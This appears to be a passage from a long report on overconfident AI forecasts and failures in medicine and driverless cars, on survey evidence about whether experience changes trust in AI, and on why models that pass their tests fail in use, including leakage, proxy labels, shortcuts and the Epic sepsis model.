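Hinton has partly changed his mind. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was more self-critical in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it a bad prediction and explained that demand for health care is elastic, so hospitals do more scans when scans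 get cheaper. He had also misunderstood the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who, in a passage quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), "never talked to people" and only interpreted scans. He has not withdrawn his view that machines will do most of the reading.

The forecast may have done some harm. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. The record number of training places suggests the overall effect was small. But American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have faced a shortage for years after recognizing the mistake.

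### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 for beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then used the Watson name for medical products and boasted that its AI could "outthink cancer", according to Digital Diagnostics' *A Reality Check On Artificial Intelligence*. Its main product for cancer doctors, Watson for Oncology, took in a patient's details and recommended treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it largely on invented cases, labelling each with the treatment they would choose. These labels therefore reflected the preferences of one hospital's doctors and contained no information about patient outcomes.

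Hospitals evaluated Watson mainly by checking how often it agreed with their own doctors. In a study of 638 breast cancer patients in India, it agreed with the hospital's panel of specialists 93% of the time. At a hospital in Copenhagen, it agreed with the doctors only about a third of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The gap shows how much agreement depended on whether local doctors practised medicine as doctors in New York did. These comparisons didn't measure whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice. Yu and colleagues had also used specialists' opinions as their standard, but their judges came from outside the hospital and weren't told the source of each prescription.

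In 2018 the news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents, which said that specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one case, Watson suggested treating a man who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital replied that this was a test case involving no real patient. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already abandoned a separate Watson project after spending $62 million on it and never using it to treat patients. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

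### Models for COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers an urgent problem and a lot of new data, and within weeks they were publishing models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would die. Wynants and colleagues reviewed these models in the *British Medical Journal* and kept updating the review. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models and recommended none. The last update assessed 606 new models and tests of existing models that predicted how the disease would develop. It rated only 29 of these at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk, meaning that flaws in the study had probably made the model look better than it was. The most common flaw was too few patients.

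Models that read chest scans did even worse. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, screened 2,212 papers and found 62 sound enough to review in detail. They judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their examples of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of scans of children aged one to five, so a network could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

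These reviews are the clearest evidence in this history that builders were overconfident, because the reviewers applied one set of criteria to every model they could find. But Wynants and colleagues also found a handful of models that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. One was QCOVID, a risk model that applied ordinary statistical methods to good data from the records of millions of people in England. In February 2021 the government used it to add about 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to shield at home, which moved many of them up the queue for vaccination.

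### Driverless cars

Carmakers and technology companies made their boldest forecasts around the same time as Hinton. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither forecast came true. Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off.

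On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed category, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and they had made the system wait one second before braking hard because they worried about false alarms.

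The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber suspended its tests for nine months and sold the driverless division in 2020.

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business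 in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business.

Some of that competition came from Waymo, which had opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and kept expanding after Cruise stopped. It was wrong to conclude from the Uber crash that driverless taxis would not arrive, and also wrong to believe Ford's date.

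### Who grew cautious, and when

Caution spread through different fields at different times. The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) describes how funders abandoned AI in the 1970s, partly because of a critical British report in 1973, just as work on programs like MYCIN was beginning. Some builders were cautious even when there was little enthusiasm for AI, such as the team that withheld a neural network for pneumonia patients in the 1990s. Long after the first warnings, hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial sepsis alarm before an outside test in 2021 found that it missed most cases.

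Sceptics have also had to revise their views. Schwartz and colleagues believed that only programs that reasoned about the causes of disease could cope with its many forms, and that doctors could not reasonably rely on a program that did not explain itself. Networks that read scans do no such reasoning, yet many doctors rely on them. Shortliffe suggests that an explanation matters less when doctors can check the answer themselves. In much of the world, for example, computers now interpret heart traces first, and a cardiologist can check the result by looking at the trace. He still wants explanations from programs that advise on diagnosis or treatment, which are much closer to the programs Schwartz and colleagues had in mind.

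The market has kept growing despite this caution. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had about 700 entries in late 2023. By early 2026 there were 1,400 such devices, according to Knowable Magazine, and about three-quarters were for radiology. A listed device may sit unused, as MYCIN did, so these figures are a better measure of what companies can sell than of what doctors use.

Some people in this history changed their minds. Schwartz kept his date of 2000, but by 1987 he described the change as only possible. Hinton revised his view of radiologists' work, and Ford dropped its deadline. Shortliffe, who lived through the collapse of the 1980s, found the new enthusiasm of 2019 "both refreshing and frightening" but still thought the field had a bright future.

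Much of the caution, however, came from people who had never made the early promises. Statisticians reviewed the COVID-19 models, accident investigators examined the Uber crash, and journalists obtained the Watson documents. In *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the people predicting the end of his profession had understood computer vision but not radiology. A radiologist who already thought so in 2016 and says so to a reporter in 2026 has not become more cautious. Press coverage could shift from optimism to doubt because reporters had started interviewing different people, even if nobody had changed their mind. To find out whether experience changes practitioners' views, researchers have to ask the same people before and after they have worked with a model.

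## Does experience make people trust these models less?

The evidence does not show that people simply start out keen on these models and lose trust with experience. Frequent users of AI tools tend to trust them more than occasional users do. People who know more about models, or have spent longer in their profession, tend to be more critical, though the difference is sometimes tiny. More experienced programmers also hand over more of their work to AI tools. Very few studies question the same people before and after they have worked with a model. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of different people each year, interviews that compare experts with beginners, and short laboratory experiments.

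Part of the confusion arises because "experience" can mean years in a profession, skill with models, or time with one particular tool. A cardiologist who has practised for 30 years may not know how neural networks are trained, while a 24-year-old who has built dozens of them may never have met a patient. Either may have used a particular tool for only an afternoon.

### Expert and novice data scientists

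In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists worked with a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants also had SHAP, a popular tool that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each input, such as a passenger's age or ticket class. They thought aloud as they worked, answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model, and then gave an interview. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

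The novices went quickly to the SHAP charts and based their understanding on them. They read each chart closely, went back to it before answering, and treated what it showed as fact. The experts began with the data. They asked what the prediction was for, formed hypotheses, and used SHAP mainly to check them. Several could not work out how the tool calculated its values, and the experts often ignored the charts and wrote their own code.

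Both habits led to mistakes. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive, when the reverse was true, and then took an individual prediction as confirmation. Several experts noticed odd results that came from faults in the data or the model, but blamed SHAP and trusted it even less. Only two experts realised that the charts had helped to expose the faults.

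The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a difference of two-thirds of a question out of ten. Scores within each group varied a lot, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11}+\frac{17.3^2}{12}}\approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is slightly larger than the difference, so the novices' lead could easily be chance. The questions were also about reading the model's outputs, which favours people who study the charts. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that the experts' caution helped them on this test, and the experts were about as confident as the novices.

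Naqvi and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, although their paper's title suggests a journey from curiosity to caution. They sorted their 23 participants, all aged 21 to 30, mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. "Expert" therefore refers to skill with models and has little to do with years in a job. Training may have made the experts cautious, or cautious people may be more likely to learn the subject thoroughly.

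The recruitment also showed that people's accounts of their own expertise can be unreliable. A first call on public forums brought in 400 people with high test scores. In interviews, most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the session. The researchers recruited again through more trusted channels. They also dropped a questionnaire that asked people to rate their own AI skills, because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

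### Knowing less and wanting more

Tully, Longoni and Appel found a similar pattern among the general public in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about what AI is and how it works were typically more willing to use it. People the researchers had asked to guess the result expected the opposite.

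The less AI-literate participants tended to see AI as less capable and less ethical than others did. Tully and colleagues attribute their willingness to use it to a sense of magic. Watching a program write a poem inspires awe if you don't know how it can do so. This fits their finding that the link between low literacy and willingness appeared only for tasks that seem to need human qualities.

This does not show that knowledge destroys trust. Willingness to use AI for many things, heavy use, and reliance on it for something important are different attitudes, and literacy need not affect them all in the same way. Someone willing to use AI to write a birthday poem, plan a holiday and suggest a recipe would count as very receptive, but might use it only once a month and refuse to use it for a diagnosis. A radiologist might use a single tool all day and want nothing to do with the rest. Also,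 most of these participants were consumers or students with no professional duty to get the answer right.

### After seeing a model make a mistake

People who use a model will sometimes see it fail, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the effect of this in the five experiments of *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Depending on the experiment, participants either used business students' applications to forecast how well they would do or ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were, while others saw a person's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's.

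Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The veterans' hospital in Dawes's account seems to have reacted the same way when it gave up its formula because of the formula's obvious errors.

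Losing a lot of confidence after one mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor thinks a new model is equally likely to be a good one that errs in 5% of cases or a poor one that errs in 20%. The doctor then sees it make an error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the poor one rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.20}{0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0.05}=80\%$$

It would take about eight correct answers in a row to bring the probability that the model has a 20% error rate back down to 50%. But the doctor should now expect the model to err in 17% of cases, since $0.8\times 20\%+0.2\times 5\%=17\%$. If the doctor errs in 25% of cases, the model is still the better choice. Participants in the experiments mistakenly held the model to a harsher standard than the alternative.

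People are not always averse to algorithms, however. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail, which may be why the two sets of results differ. Years of forecasting had made professionals more confident in their own judgement, so they relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

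*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), also by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This suggests that people object partly to having no control, and that distrust after a bad first experience with a model need not be permanent. However, these were brief experiments with modest bonuses, and participants didn't have to answer for errors that harmed a patient.

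### Programmers by seniority and by use

The largest surveys of people who work with models cover software developers, tens of thousands of whom respond each year. These developers mostly use general-purpose language models to write and correct code. Most of their decisions are not high-stakes, and they can often check an answer by running the code.

In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), run by a question-and-answer website for programmers, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Experienced developers were the most cautious, as the company said, but only slightly. Of these developers, 2.6% trusted the tools highly, compared with 3.1% of all respondents, and 20% distrusted them highly, compared with 19.6%. These differences are too small to support a general claim that experience makes people more cautious.

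Trust varied far more with how often people used the tools. In the same survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). A smaller poll in February 2026, which the company designed with OpenAI, had almost 900 respondents. Among them, 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Early-career developers were more likely than experienced ones to use AI every day (68% against 56%), so a comparison of trust by seniority partly reflects how often each group uses AI.

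None of this proves that using a tool builds trust, because people who distrust a tool tend to use it less. Suppose 100 programmers adopt a tool and 60 of them trust it. A year later, only 40 do. Thirty of those 40 use it daily and 10 use it weekly. Of the 60 who distrust it, 20 use it daily and 40 use it weekly. A survey would then find that 60% of daily users trust the tool but only 20% of weekly users do, even though a year's experience had lowered trust overall.

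JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI ones, surveyed 28,945 developers between May and July 2026 and found a wider gap by seniority. According to ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions above their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. But the question asked developers to compare AI's solutions with their own. If senior developers write better code, fewer of them should prefer the AI's solutions, even if everyone judges the AI the same way.

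How developers use the tools suggests the opposite. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reports on more than 15,000 professional developers in the same JetBrains survey. Among those with six or more years' experience, 25% let AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks independently) write over 80% of their code, compared with 17% of those with three to five years and 18% of those with one or two. Junior developers more often wrote code themselves with AI's help. Senior developers also did more to direct the agents, supplying guidelines, specifications and ways to verify their work, and good tests make it safer to delegate to a program that is sometimes wrong.

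### What yearly surveys cannot show

Stack Overflow's annual surveys appear to show trust in AI falling sharply and then recovering. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that distrust had risen from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%.

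The recovery is largely a product of the questions. In 2025 the company asked how far people trusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026 it asked 14,304 people to pick the statement that best fitted them:

| Trust in AI output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
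| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of every row that expresses any trust. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose the top row in 2026 without having changed their mind. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because the company has given the share who trusted AI that year as 29%, 31% and 33% in different places.

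The earlier fall is harder to dismiss. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%, down from 40%. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which would draw people away from both trust and distrust. That could account for some of the fall in trust, but it should also have reduced distrust, which instead rose by 15 points. General opinion of AI tools also worsened in 2025 and then mostly held steady. The share of respondents with a favourable view fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, then reached 62.0% in 2026. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%, then to 21.5%.

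The mix of respondents also changed. Stack Overflow's survey received over 49,000 responses in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Waters (2026) notes that the company recruits mainly through its own channels, so the site's keenest users are the most likely to take part. Many programmers now ask AI their simple questions and visit the site less. Those who have stopped visiting probably include some of AI's heaviest users, and they are unlikely to see the survey.

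The mix of countries in the sample also affects the result. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If Indian developers replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points without anyone changing their mind. This type of survey is called a repeated cross-section because it takes a new sample each time. It can measure how a population's opinion shifts if the sampling and questions stay the same, but it cannot show how any individual's opinion changes.

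The models also changed. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026) reports that, according to JetBrains, the share of developers willing to let AI write application logic rose from 18% to 50% in a year, and the share willing to let it review code rose from 33% to 43%. Developers had gained a year's experience, but their tools had also become much better, so a sceptic who refused in 2025 might have agreed in 2026 without changing their standard.

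To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question about the same version of a tool, before they first used it and again some months later. A comparison group without the tool would help rule out the influence of the news. Researchers would also need to follow up with people who stopped using the tool, or the final survey would include only those who liked it.

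One experiment came close to testing this for a narrower belief, that AI saves programmers time. Between February and June 2025, the research group METR studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on software projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Libnanews (2026) reports that AI had actually made them 19% slower.

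AI tools have since changed too much for the slowdown to be a good guide to current ones. When METR tried a new experiment, some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. But the original result shows how little people can learn from using a tool if nobody measures the outcome. After working with AI on dozens of real tasks between them, these programmers changed their estimate of its effect on their speed by only four percentage points, although correcting it would have taken a change of more than forty.

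### Scientists and doctors

Scientists seem to have become more critical of AI as they used it more. The publisher Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers for the 2024 edition of its *ExplanAItions* study and 2,430 for the 2025 edition. The share using AI rose from 57% to 84%, and the share worried about errors and made-up answers rose from 51% to 64%. In 2024, researchers thought AI already outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but in 2025 they thought so for less than a third.

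Declining quality can't explain this, because the models had improved. Researchers who had only read about AI may have discovered its faults when they tried it. But Wiley surveyed a new sample each year, and the people who took up AI in 2025 may have been more doubtful from the start than those who were already using it in 2024. In that case, the average user would have become more critical even if nobody had changed their mind.

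American doctors have moved in the opposite direction. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) compares three rounds:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors surveyed | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,692 |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |

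If these were random samples, chance could hardly explain the 11-point rise in the share who see an advantage. The two-point rise in excitement since 2024 is well within sampling error. In 2026, 40% of doctors were still equally excited and concerned. The Association's headline figure for use is 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The Association also added two purposes to the list of 15 it asked about, which would raise the figure slightly.

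These doctors were mostly judging AI that summarises and writes documents. The most common use in 2026 was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Other common uses were writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), documenting visits and billing codes (28%), and summarising patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. A mistake in a summary can hurt a patient, but the doctor still makes the decision and can check the original document. A doctor who likes using a program that writes up visits has learned very little about whether to trust one that reads scans.

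The doctors with the fewest years in the profession were the most worried on one question, whether AI would erode their own skills. Among those with less than ten years in practice, 35% were seriously concerned about this, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Newer doctors have more to lose because they are still acquiring the skills. Their worry gets some support from an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked with a programming library they didn't know, and some were allowed to use an AI assistant. According to Libnanews, those with the assistant scored 50% on a test of understanding immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. The test could not show whether the gap would last.

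Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, had a tool that used a general-purpose language model to check their notes during a visit and warn them of possible errors in diagnosis or treatment. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues report that every clinician with the tool who answered a survey thought it had improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Clinicians also left fewer of the tool's most serious warnings unresolved as the project went on, which is better evidence of growing trust than a survey taken at the end.

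Experience alone may not have produced this trust. Penda promoted the tool and had colleagues coach clinicians who were slow to adopt it. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a warning. The tool's design probably helped too, because unlike MYCIN, it stayed in the background unless it found a problem, and clinicians could ignore it.

### Less trust, or trust with conditions?

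Many practitioners seem to learn from experience where a tool is reliable and where it isn't. An experienced user might then trust it more than a beginner would for one task and less for another. Researchers who ask a single question about trust would miss this, because the answer would average the two.

The 2026 answers from programmers fit this description well. Nearly half said their trust depended on being able to check the work, and another third limited it to low-risk tasks or excluded important decisions. Their habits were similar. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake reaches customers at once. The senior developers in JetBrains's survey, who were harder to impress but delegated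 more, also fit the description. The evidence for conditional trust is therefore better than the evidence for a general decline in trust, although no survey has followed people as they moved from one attitude to the other.

Developers often don't check AI-written code, even when they don't fully trust it. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* describes a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it to their project. 38% found AI's code harder to review than a colleague's. In JetBrains's survey, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced. Both companies have products to sell, but the complaint is believable, and people under pressure will be tempted to skip the check even if they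 still say they believe in it.

The condition that programmers mention most often is being able to check the output quickly, which is impossible in many high-stakes decisions. A programmer can run a test and see within seconds whether the code works. A caseworker who receives a risk score for a child has no quick way to verify it, and a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether the prediction was right. Over years of use, they would become familiar with such a score but have few chances to learn when it is wrong.

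## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

A judge or caseworker who can't check a model's predictions has to rely on its builders' tests on held-out cases. The test scores are trustworthy only if new cases resemble the old ones, the label records what people want to know, and the test leaves out any information that would be missing when the decision is made. These conditions are often not met, sometimes because people have begun acting on the model's predictions.

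Epic Systems' sepsis model has had most of these problems. Epic, which sells medical-records software to American hospitals, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Outside researchers have tested it repeatedly.

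### When the answer leaks into the data

Leakage means that a model's data contain clues to the answer that nobody will have when the prediction is needed. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Such a model will score well on tests, but a doctor who knows that a patient takes these drugs doesn't need the prediction.

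Builders can also cause leakage by preparing their data in the wrong order. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, simulates 50 patients with 5,000 measurements each, all random noise, so no model can do better than a 50% error rate. But if the builders pick the 100 measurements that best match the labels of all 50 patients before holding some patients back for testing, the measured error averages 3%, because the test patients' data was used to choose the inputs.

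Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews from 17 fields that had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list doesn't measure how common leakage is across all research, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected only reviews that had found errors. They also checked the 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published complete code and data, and found errors in four. Those four were the only ones that claimed complex models did much better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and almost disappeared in the fourth. Narayanan admits that he has made several such errors in his own applied work and expects to make more.

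Leakage also inflated the apparent accuracy of Epic's first model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, so a high score might only reflect what a doctor already suspected. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It measured ranking with the AUC, the share of random pairs (one patient with sepsis, one without) in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

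| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 47% | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the flags were correct about as often as random picks would have been. Any model would do somewhat worse in the early hours, when it has fewer test results, but this model's warnings were worthless before treatment started, when a warning is most useful. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said they suspected that some of the model's data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

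Leakage is the easiest of these faults to fix once somebody finds it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sheet of 21 questions for builders to answer about their data, and report that it would have exposed all four errors in the civil war papers. They concede that readers can't verify the answers without the code. Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. The model's AUC fell by just one to three points when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 89% to 75% when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered lactate, a blood test for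 suspected sepsis. Some of the model's accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicions.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can predict its label accurately and still fail because the label is a poor stand-in for what matters. The best-known case is a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its builders wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but trained it to predict the cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the model's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital.

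The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. So they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 18% to 47%.

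No test on held-out cases could have revealed the problem, because those cases were also labelled with cost. Somebody had to notice that cost differs from need and find data on need. After that, the repair was fairly simple. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined cost with health, and the measured bias fell by 84%.

Better labels are harder to find for sepsis. Epic based its first label on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, called this label imprecise and not clinically meaningful. For the second version, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first version. But there are other official definitions, and Dutta and colleagues compared three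 of them using the same predictions for the same 198,494 hospital visits.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 89% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 85% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 94% |

A hospital could report an AUC of 85% or 94% for the same model and the same predictions. All three definitions of sepsis are also proxy labels. For example, Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it from records, counts a patient as septic only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a septic patient, that patient would count as not septic, and a warning about them would count as a false alarm. As with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, the label depends on the decision that the model is supposed to improve.

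The label's timing may be wrong too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alarm three hours before that point would then be four hours late. Clinicians may be more alert to sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward, so the true gap could be smaller.

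### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has little to do with what people care about. Unlike a leak, it may use information that is available when the model makes its prediction. It stops working when people use the model in a place where the pattern doesn't hold.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the danger with chest X-rays. The researchers trained a deep network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Its AUC was 93% on held-out images from those two places and 82% on images from a third, Indiana University. Ranking the first set of images only by which hospital they came from would have given an AUC of 86%, and a network could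 identify the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images. The pneumonia network could therefore have relied on the hospital, though these results do not prove how much it did. The COVID-19 networks that could score well by distinguishing children from adults had the same flaw.

Medical records contain many shortcuts of this kind. Brian Lee, who worked on machine learning for these records, describes some in *Deep Learning on Electronic Medical Records is doomed to fail* (Modern Descartes, 2022). A blood oxygen reading of 0% predicted good health, because nurses didn't measure patients who were obviously well and the software recorded the missing reading as zero. Visits from the hospital chaplain predicted death. Lee's own model linked pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer, with a lower risk of heart failure. He spent two days looking for the reason. Doctors don't recommend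 the test for women over 65, and heart failure typically begins around that age, so the test was a sign that the patient was younger.

Lee found this pattern by reading the weights of a logistic regression, and he doubted that anyone would find subtler ones in a deep network. He left the project "deeply disillusioned". His title now looks too sweeping, since clinicians at Penda Health found a language model useful, and it is a deep network that reads medical records. But its builders trained it on a vast range of text rather than fitting it to one hospital's paperwork, so it had less opportunity to pick up these shortcuts.

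Developers now have methods for suppressing a shortcut they know about. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues tried several on networks that used signs of a patient's age, race or sex when reading scans. The methods reduced the gaps in accuracy between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Training on images from many hospitals helps, unless the hospitals differ in the share of their patients who are ill. The two hospitals that Zech and colleagues combined differed in this way, and their network used the difference as a shortcut.

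### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on, whether or not shortcuts are involved. Patients may be older, laboratories may use different equipment, or a new disease may appear. Lee points out that even billing codes change every year, as hospitals look for ways to earn more from insurers.

Epic built its first sepsis model using data from three health care organisations. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it. This one covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. It flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of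 the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its flags were correct.

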